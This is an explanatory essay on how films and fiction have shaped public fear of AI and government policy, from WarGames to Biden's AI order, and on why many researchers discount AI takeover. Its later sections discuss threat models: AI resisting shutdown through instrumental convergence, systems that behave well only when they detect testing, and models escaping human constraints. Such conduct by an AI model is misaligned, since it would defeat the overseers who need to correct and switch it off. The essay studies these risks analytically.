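Even a strong link between watching science fiction and worrying about AI could have several explanations. People who are already uneasy about technology may choose films about technology going wrong. Another trait could also lead people to both science fiction and concern about AI, for example a habit of thinking about the distant future. Brewer and colleagues could adjust only for the differences between respondents that their survey measured.

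Films may also give people words for a worry that comes from somewhere else. Suppose a hospital pharmacist sees a new ordering system repeatedly override her corrections. When a pollster asks what worries her about AI, she says "Skynet" because it is quicker than explaining the ordering system. A researcher who counted her answer as an effect of *The Terminator* would be wrong about the cause. The Budapest students who used *The Matrix* as shorthand may have been doing something similar, although one of them said *Terminator* had influenced her without her having seen it.

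Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, asked why the robot uprising had become so prominent in politics when Hollywood also offers plenty of friendly robots. She suspected that people were already worried about the ethics of machines that kill, and that this worry made uprising stories popular in debate. Her suspicion fits Young and Carpenter's survey, in which only a few people mentioned science fiction when explaining why they opposed autonomous weapons, while the others gave philosophical, moral or tactical objections. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, and soldiers presumably don't rely on films for their knowledge of weapons.

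Carpenter and the political scientist Michael Horowitz disagreed about how much weight to give people's own reasons. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter argued that the best guide to public opinion is what people say when nobody has primed them and the question is as plain as possible. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that many people have no settled opinion and that moral attitudes are often unconscious and so hard to put into words. If he is right, a person could get a fear from a film and sincerely give a philosophical reason for it. Horowitz also pointed out that some people oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons, so an experiment on killer robots may reveal little about fear of AI.

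### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would measure belief in an AI takeover directly and randomly assign what people watch. Several weeks beforehand, researchers would ask a large sample how likely they thought various events were, with AI hidden among questions about earthquakes, pandemics and the economy. They would then give each person one of five things to watch at home:

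- a film in which AI takes over
- a film with a friendly AI
- an equally frightening disaster film without AI
- a documentary that makes the case for a takeover risk without a story
- an unrelated comedy

If the disaster film raised fear of AI as much as the takeover film did, the cause would be general gloom. If the documentary had the same effect as the takeover film, the argument would matter more than the fiction. The friendly film would show whether stories can also reduce the worry, and the comedy would provide a baseline.

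A different polling firm, with no visible connection to the films, should ask participants the follow-up questions the next day, after two weeks and after six months. It should ask for a numerical probability as well as a level of concern. It could also offer participants a small payment and let them give part of it to a group working on AI safety, which would show whether a change of opinion affects what people do. An effect that lasted six months would suggest a real change of belief, while one that vanished within two weeks would suggest that the film had only been fresh in people's minds.

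To detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who think a takeover likely, the study would need about 1,500 people for each film, or 7,500 in all. Researchers would also have to recruit enough avid science-fiction viewers to check Young and Carpenter's result, and should state in advance what counts as "avid".

Cultivation would still be difficult to test, because almost everyone in the sample would already know the Terminator, and one more film adds little to decades of them. Researchers could use a lottery to give some households a year of free access to a science-fiction channel, then compare them with the households that lost. They could also follow teenagers who have seen few such films, or compare regions where a popular series happened to arrive in different years. The lottery would give the clearest answer about cause, but only for a year of viewing. The regional comparison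 could cover a decade if researchers found places that were otherwise alike.

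## Have films and stories changed what governments do?

Films have occasionally prompted a president to ask a question sooner, and they have given officials and campaigners widely recognised images. There is no well-documented case of a film creating a policy from nothing. The best candidate, *WarGames*, led to rules about computer security rather than AI.

Crediting a film with a policy requires some idea of what the government would have done without it. A president watching a film and later signing an order is weak evidence, because presidents often do both. Better evidence comes from what officials were working on before the screening and how closely their eventual decision matched the events on screen.

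### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer nearly launches a real nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. The Reagans had often come to dinner with his parents.

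According to *Dark Territory*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan met his national security staff and sixteen members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss a new nuclear missile. He recounted the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. Some of the legislators tried not to smile. Vessey took the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later, Vessey told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which gave the NSA the leading role in computer security.

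Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they consulted Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. Ware had helped to design NORAD's software. He told them that the computer was closed in theory, but that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. He had been warning of such weaknesses since April 1967, when he gave a paper on the dangers of letting many users reach a computer over a network. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superiors not to burden the project with security. He said it would be like requiring the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. Ware's warning reached a president sixteen years after the paper, through the film,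 which the president watched on a Saturday night.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits *WarGames* with both an overhaul of military computer security and an anti-hacking law, the ancestor of today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Documents from the time support only a weaker claim.

One of them is an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). On 7 September 1983, an official at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) attached a note explaining its origin. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, and received a draft that the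 NSA had prepared. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film, but this is weak evidence against its influence, since few officials would cite a film in a national security directive.

The timing fits Kaplan's account well, and so does the draft's main novelty, its coverage of computers as well as telecommunications. The CIA official thought this changed the policy's scope significantly. But the finished directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with another reason for the change, which is that advances in microelectronics were erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing. Officials protecting telephone lines would have had to think about computers before long, regardless of what the president watched. The officials who wrote the policy also kept much of what Carter had started. An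 undated White House draft of it provides for programmes begun under his directive to continue if they served the new aims.

Congress had started even earlier. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill, held more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. In February 1983 the Congressional Research Service produced a 241-page study of computer security. Then a group of young hackers who called themselves the 414s broke into government and private computers, and the press reported it widely. One young hacker associated with the group testified at House subcommittee hearings that autumn. The subcommittee's report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), credits these break-ins with recently drawing attention to the problem.

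The film still played a part in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering anti-hacking bills watched clips from it, and that people there said it showed the threat realistically. But members had already been considering such a bill before anybody had seen the film.

*WarGames* probably sped up government action on computer security. It led President Reagan, who could get an answer from a general within a week, to ask whether such a break-in was possible, and it gave legislators a common picture of hacking. It is much less likely that the United States would have had no computer security policy or hacking law without the film. Because the film and the 414s hacking group both attracted attention in the same few months, nobody can say how much each contributed.

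The popular picture of computer crime was somewhat misleading. The House subcommittee found that the press concentrated on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people who had permission to use the computers. WarGames, the film whose plot Reagan retold to sixteen members of Congress, was also about an outsider.

Ware testified to the same subcommittee in October 1983. He warned that Congress would have to keep returning to computer security because attackers would respond to each new defence. Members of Congress objected to giving the NSA, which was forbidden to spy on Americans, so much power over domestic computers, and they passed a law that removed that power. According to Kaplan, the issue then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it revived around 1997, when an NSA team used commercially available equipment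 to break into the Defense Department's networks as an exercise. A few months later, real hackers broke into military networks. Officials suspected Iran or Russia, but the culprits were two youngsters in California. By then, few senior officials remembered NSDD-145, and some may never have heard of it.

Everything that followed from Reagan's question concerned hacking, but half of the film is about control. In the story, the Air Force has given a computer control of its missiles because human crews hesitated to launch them. Lasker recalled that General James Hartinger, whom he and Parkes met on a tour of NORAD, liked the film's message about keeping people in charge. Hartinger told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take humans "out of the loop" so that it could move faster.

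This half of the story had no clear effect on policy. The 1983 draft defines security as protection against interception, unauthorised access and similar threats, and does not discuss how much a military computer should decide. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes the film led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and the Americans to put more people in the loop, but he offers no evidence. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with Reagan, remembers a sobering evening but insists that Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before he saw any film at Camp David.

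### Scientists and novelists as advisers

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses "the WarGames Effect" for cases like Ware's, in which an expert's warning reaches politicians through a film. He told MEL Magazine that many scientists advise film-makers because they hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause. The scientists who worked on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth, and Kirby thinks they succeeded.

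Doing the same for an AI takeover is harder. The threat in an asteroid film is much like the real one, a large rock heading for the Earth. A film-style takeover adds a conscious, vengeful machine that few AI researchers expect, so it may increase the giggling.

Novelists have sometimes taken their ideas directly to a president. Soon after Reagan's election, the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle gathered dozens of authors and experts at Niven's house to draw up proposals for space policy. According to New America, Reagan took wording from their reports for his March 1983 speech proposing a shield against nuclear missiles, and he hardly consulted his own experts. The government spent billions of dollars on the project, which critics called "Star Wars", with very little success in intercepting missiles.

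This may be a larger influence than *WarGames* had, but it came from policy advice that Niven and Pournelle sent the president, not from their stories. Some people trace the shield to a death ray in a film Reagan made in 1940, or to the glass domes in the Mars novels he read when he was young, but those are guesses. Reagan certainly borrowed from fiction in conversation. He was so fond of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* that he kept suggesting the Americans and the Soviets would unite if aliens invaded, and he baffled Mikhail Gorbachev by raising the idea with him.

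Experts judged the two projects differently. Latham confirmed within days that the danger in *WarGames* was real. Reynolds (2023) recounts in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that David Parnas, a computer scientist on the missile shield's computing panel, resigned in 1985 because he did not think the shield's software could be trusted. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also thought the shield technically impossible.

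### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

At Camp David in 2023, another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, reported that he had seen it before he signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

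Biden had already been concerned about AI for some time. His Cabinet discussed it at two meetings and his science advisers at another two. In June 2023, a month before the film opened, he met civil society advocates in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and the order built on these. Reed said the president had been impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, bad poetry, and software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien link the fake images and voices directly to one of Biden's priorities, labelling AI-generated content.

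Most of the order dealt with matters other than rogue machines, such as privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers. The part closest to the film required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. The models covered included those that could make possible "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. That describes the Entity fairly well, but researchers had been writing about the same risk for years, and nothing Reed said connects the wording with the film.

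Biden's viewing also differed from Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*, which mattered because officials could check the film's premise. Reagan asked whether people could get into military computers, and a Pentagon official could answer within a week. Nobody could have told Biden that quickly whether an AI would one day behave like the Entity. A film whose premise officials cannot check may add to a president's unease, but it gives his staff little to act on.

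Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Killer robots at the United Nations

The debate over autonomous weapons has drawn on fiction for much longer. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty against such weapons. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas, Mary Wareham published an article on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". When governments held their first talks on the subject at the United Nations that May, the *Wall Street Journal* published "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", a title that apparently refers to the second *Terminator* film.

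Charli Carpenter, who found in her surveys that the phrase "killer robots" barely changed public opinion, also studied the campaigners by interviewing leading advocates and observing campaign events. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) found that science fiction eased conversation more than it motivated the activists. A diplomat who has never read about autonomous weapons has heard of the Terminator, so a joke about it can open the discussion. The case for a ban was more sober, and Human Rights Watch argued it largely from the laws of war in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*.

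Activists had a reason to play down the influence of films, because their opponents accused them of exploiting it. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, for example, blames activists for a policy debate that has to "struggle through endless Terminator tropes". An interviewee who knew of this criticism might not have admitted that a film had led her to become an activist. But Carpenter also watched her interviewees at work, so she did not rely entirely on what they told her.

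Defence officials also invoke The Terminator, and Reynolds collected several American examples. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know what is in the mind of a machine that can kill and has artificial intelligence. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones. People who remember the film could be persuaded by Selva's question to be cautious, or by Work's to keep up with China and Russia.

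American diplomats told more hopeful stories about autonomous weapons. Researchers compared the first two *Terminator* films with the written statements that the United States submitted to the United Nations talks between 2014 and 2022, and found what they called "machine guardians" in both. In the statements, autonomous weapons protect people from harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy. In the second film, a reprogrammed Terminator guards a boy and obeys him.

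The comparison shows that the films contain material for both sides of the argument, which people who cite them as a warning tend to forget. But it is poor evidence that the films influenced the diplomats. Armed forces have long defended precision weapons by saying they spare civilians, so officials could have written the same statements without ever seeing an action film.

There is little sign that fiction changed any government's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. The campaign's name must have helped it get into the newspapers, and the United Nations took up the subject about a year after the launch, which is quick for arms control. But by 2022, eight years of talks had not produced a treaty.

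Reynolds fears that talk of Terminators hides the more ordinary ways in which armies use AI. He points to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to process and analyse data that will shape decisions about whom to attack, and to a claim by the company Palantir that its software was informing targeting in Ukraine. If the films distracted anybody, it was more likely the legislators and voters who might otherwise have asked about such projects than the Pentagon, which was running Maven. Reynolds does not measure whether the films had this effect, but the worry is reasonable and resembles the House subcommittee's complaint in 1984 that the press was preoccupied with teenage hackers.

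### "Science fiction" as an objection

A technology's resemblance to fiction can make it harder for officials to win support for it. Reynolds quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan's testimony to Congress that military AI seemed like science fiction to anybody who hadn't had the chance to use it. "We have to have people believe it's real," he said. The same resemblance can help people who want to stop a law.

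California's legislature debated such a law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down completely. The state could have sued them over disasters such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Financial Times* that the bill would create massive liabilities for "science-fiction risks".

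The label "science fiction" suited some parts of the bill better than others. Criminals and hostile states already carried out cyberattacks, and the bill's supporters feared that AI would make them worse. The bill also covered serious harm by a model acting with little human supervision, which was more speculative in 2024. Critics who called all of it science fiction did not have to say which risk was unreal, or why. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made a more useful objection, which supporters could at least answer with evidence. She argued that the bill gave too much weight to extreme risks and too little to existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination.

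The label probably didn't decide the outcome. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after several AI companies had lobbied against it. His stated reasons were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he signed a narrower law the following year.

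By late 2026 some official warnings had become harder to dismiss in this way, because they referred to things AI systems had already done. In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to "Trump on superintelligence", a LessWrong post from that month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

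Investigators can check whether a model has escaped its constraints, much as Latham could find out whether outsiders could get into the Pentagon's computers. They cannot check the warning about human survival in the same way, because it is a forecast. An essay in a party journal does not bind developers, though it may indicate what Chinese leaders are willing to consider. Its readers may well have seen *The Terminator*, but they can judge the evidence about today's models without relying on the film.

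## Why do many AI researchers discount takeover scenarios?

Many AI researchers discount takeover scenarios because they see no reason why a machine would want power, or because they expect people to have enough time to correct whatever goes wrong. The argument about time has weakened a good deal since 2025. Many researchers who discount takeover nevertheless think their field should take catastrophic risks seriously, and by late 2026 some of the field's best-known figures were describing a takeover as a danger of the next few years.

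### A panel to answer popular fears

Sixteen years before Andrew Ng complained about the "science-fiction risks" in California's bill, he joined a panel that examined such risks. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened the panel in 2008. Its 25 members were established AI researchers, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, as well as Margaret Boden, Sebastian Thrun, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich.

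Popular fears were one reason for the panel. AAAI mentioned Asimov's laws of robotics, Good's intelligence explosion and films about losing control of intelligent machines when it described the panel's task. The members were to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long-term future of AI.

In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One of its three working groups thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the more ordinary problems of using AI. It suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable about them.

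The interim report doesn't explain why they felt comfortable. It comes closest when Horvitz and Selman contrast their meeting at Asilomar, in California, with the more urgent one that molecular biologists held there in 1975, and remark that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a fair reason in 2009 to think that an intelligence explosion was a long way off, but not to think that people would keep control if one came.

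The panel also wanted more research. Its members agreed on the value of better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely it was. Another working group recommended preparing for malicious software that learns, although the panel knew of no criminals who had built any. The panel reassured the public but also told researchers to study the problem, so people who remember only the reassurance make the panel sound more dismissive than it was.

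### Would a machine want power?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued that people who fear a takeover misunderstand what would motivate an AI. When he directed AI research at Facebook, he said that AIs would have no destructive emotions, such as jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation, "unless we build these emotions into them". People want to survive and to outdo their rivals because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and machines have no such history. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker similarly argued that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

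In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine doesn't need emotions to try to stay switched on. Instrumental convergence is enough to make staying switched on a subgoal of whatever objective the machine has, along with acquiring money or computing power.

Russell overstated the point when he wrote that any objective brings with it a subgoal of avoiding shutdown. A chess program will lose the game if someone unplugs it, but it never tries to prevent this, because it can consider only moves on a board. The subgoal can arise only in a system that represents the possibility of being stopped and has some means of preventing it. LeCun is right about the chess program, but Russell is probably right about a capable agent that can read its owners' email and rent computers. Developers now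 sell agents of roughly that kind, so LeCun's argument applies to a smaller share of AI systems than it did when he made it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals people had given it would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell answered that it might understand this and carry on, because the problems would not count in its objective. Brooks has a point about crude misunderstandings, since a system that can outwit the owners of a bottle factory can surely tell that they don't want to go bankrupt. But understanding people's goals doesn't require sharing them, as confidence tricksters show. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

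According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". He compared this to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison works only for a system that is better than people at anticipating attempts to switch it off, and many sceptics doubt that anyone will build one soon. The off switch should usually work on a weaker system, provided somebody notices the trouble in time and can do without the system.

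Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that certain opinions about AI risk tend to go together. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academic researchers. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to believe that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others regarded advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 37% agreed with the statement about tools, 35% with the one about turning AIs off and 51% with the one about self-preservation. About one in eleven respondents worked on AI safety, and they disagreed with the off-switch statement far more strongly than the academics did.

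### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

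The asteroid example is slightly unfair, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Ng could reply that researchers who start too early may solve the wrong problem. His comparison therefore depends heavily on superintelligence being far off.

In March 2025, many AI researchers still believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far off, or at least that the field was taking the wrong approach to it. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In an AAAI survey of 475 respondents that month, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 77% of the respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of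 pursuing AGI directly. In Severin Field's survey, which used a stricter definition of AGI as AI better at science than the best human scientists, 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought it was too far away to worry about.

These figures predate the advances of 2026, when AI systems began producing new mathematics in quantity. A respondent who answered "unlikely" in March 2025 might well answer differently now. The AAAI question was also about a method rather than a date or a danger, so someone could have agreed that scaling would fail and still expected a new method to succeed within a few years. The argument that a takeover is far off has weakened more than the other arguments for discounting one.

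### Fixing faults along the way

Most technologies became safe because engineers learned from failures, as when investigators find the faulty part in a crashed aeroplane and the manufacturer changes the next one. Pinker expected something similar for AI and trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove serious risks. Russell noted that those societies had also produced the Fukushima accident and global warming. He wrote that a safety culture works because people in it point out what could go wrong, so it makes little sense to cite it as a reason to keep quiet.

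A harder problem is that engineers can correct only the faults they can see. Developers make language models more helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If a rater can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training may reward the wrong one, a problem that aircraft makers don't face when they investigate a crash. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported in November that Paul Christiano, one of the technique's creators, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, now consider it a temporary band-aid.

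Engineers also need the first serious failure to be survivable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the sceptics some support on this point, noting that a loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. It adds that researchers had described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. The comparison is reassuring about systems as simple as viruses, but less so about AI that could make new plans when someone tries to remove it, which viruses do not usually do.

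Even a visible and survivable fault takes time to fix, and competition reduces the time available. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that no company could easily slow down alone. Unlike a survey, the statement doesn't show how many employees disagreed, but its signers worked at the companies that would have to fix such faults, and they doubted that they would have enough time.

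### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, look for safety in how organisations adopt AI. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish what AI can do from what people and organisations use it for. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace. They also argue that organisations won't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable on less important ones. The owners of the bottle factory would have tried their system on a single production line first, and would have found out there if it took its instructions absurdly literally.

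Slow adoption is a good argument against the film version, in which machines take over the world's factories and armies in a night. It is a weaker argument against a gradual handover, which would happen through slow adoption. Each office might act sensibly in giving AI another task after a successful trial, yet people could still end up unable to take the tasks back. A system would also pass these trials if it behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

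The AI industry could escape most of these delays, because a company that uses AI to do its own research does not have to wait for hospitals to retrain their staff or for courts to change their rules. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty of the 25 gave a clear view on what companies would do with systems that could speed up such research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep the systems for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

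Physical limits would still apply inside the company. Eleven of the interviewees mentioned a shortage of computing power and five a shortage of data, though some saw computing power as an engineering problem that money could solve. Several doubted that AI could choose good research questions, even if it could carry out experiments that people had chosen. Sixteen were somewhat sceptical about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about AI's effect on the economy than about the speed of AI research.

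### Careers, money and unfamiliar ideas

Some researchers may also have personal reasons for avoiding the subject. An interviewee at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that academics feel unable to discuss these scenarios in case they "lose funding or something". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised them in a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem uninformed about it. This habit has often served academics well, because AI has a long history of unfulfilled promises. Andrew Critch and David Krueger had written about academics' reluctance some years earlier.

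Russell also suspected that tribalism led researchers to unite against what they saw as attacks on their field. Etzioni, another member of the 2008 panel, had compared fear of AI to the fear of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars. Russell compared such responses to calling nuclear safety engineers "against electricity".

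The pressures at the companies are the opposite. All the interviewees who worked there said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that these conversations were welcome. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take such jobs. Some sceptical interviewees also noted that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. But in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. The survey's industry category covered firms of every kind, which may explain why its result differs from the interviews.

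The interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training programme in AI safety.

Severin Field proposed a more innocent explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link between familiarity and concern was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Concern may also lead to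 familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including an extract from Russell on misalignment, a vivid near-future scenario and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result does not support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if they read the right article.

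### What surveys of researchers show

AI researchers can sound frightened or relaxed depending on whether a survey asks them for a probability or for their biggest worry. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked them for the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

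Dietterich, who had sat on the 2008 panel and later became president of AAAI, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take a survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people how likely extinction is promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. O'Donovan and colleagues made a similar complaint and added that asking for a forecast hides how uncertain researchers are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

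| Survey | Who answered | Question or topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Probability of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | The one thing that worries you most | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| Severin Field, published February 2025 | 111 people in machine learning | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
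| AAAI, March 2025 | 475 respondents | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, interviewed | Risks of automating AI research | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent |

The 3% became the headline result of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. More researchers named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). But some answers about losing control fell under other headings, including alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%). An answer could count under several headings, so the three total at most about 8%. That is close to the one in ten American adults who mentioned control of AI in response to an open question from Pew, although Pew's question was worded differently.

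O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their question can't establish that because, like Pew, they asked only for the main worry. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, which suggests that many researchers do expect something extraordinary. Even so, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

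The response rate was about 8% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues and 10% for Severin Field's, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Self-selection can have a large effect. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience gave an average of about 50% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one, roughly three times the researchers' average.

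The newest survey suggests more concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because of job losses or cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't show how many expect a takeover. But it does suggest that support for slowing down now extends well beyond safety specialists.

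### Rejecting the film but not the risk

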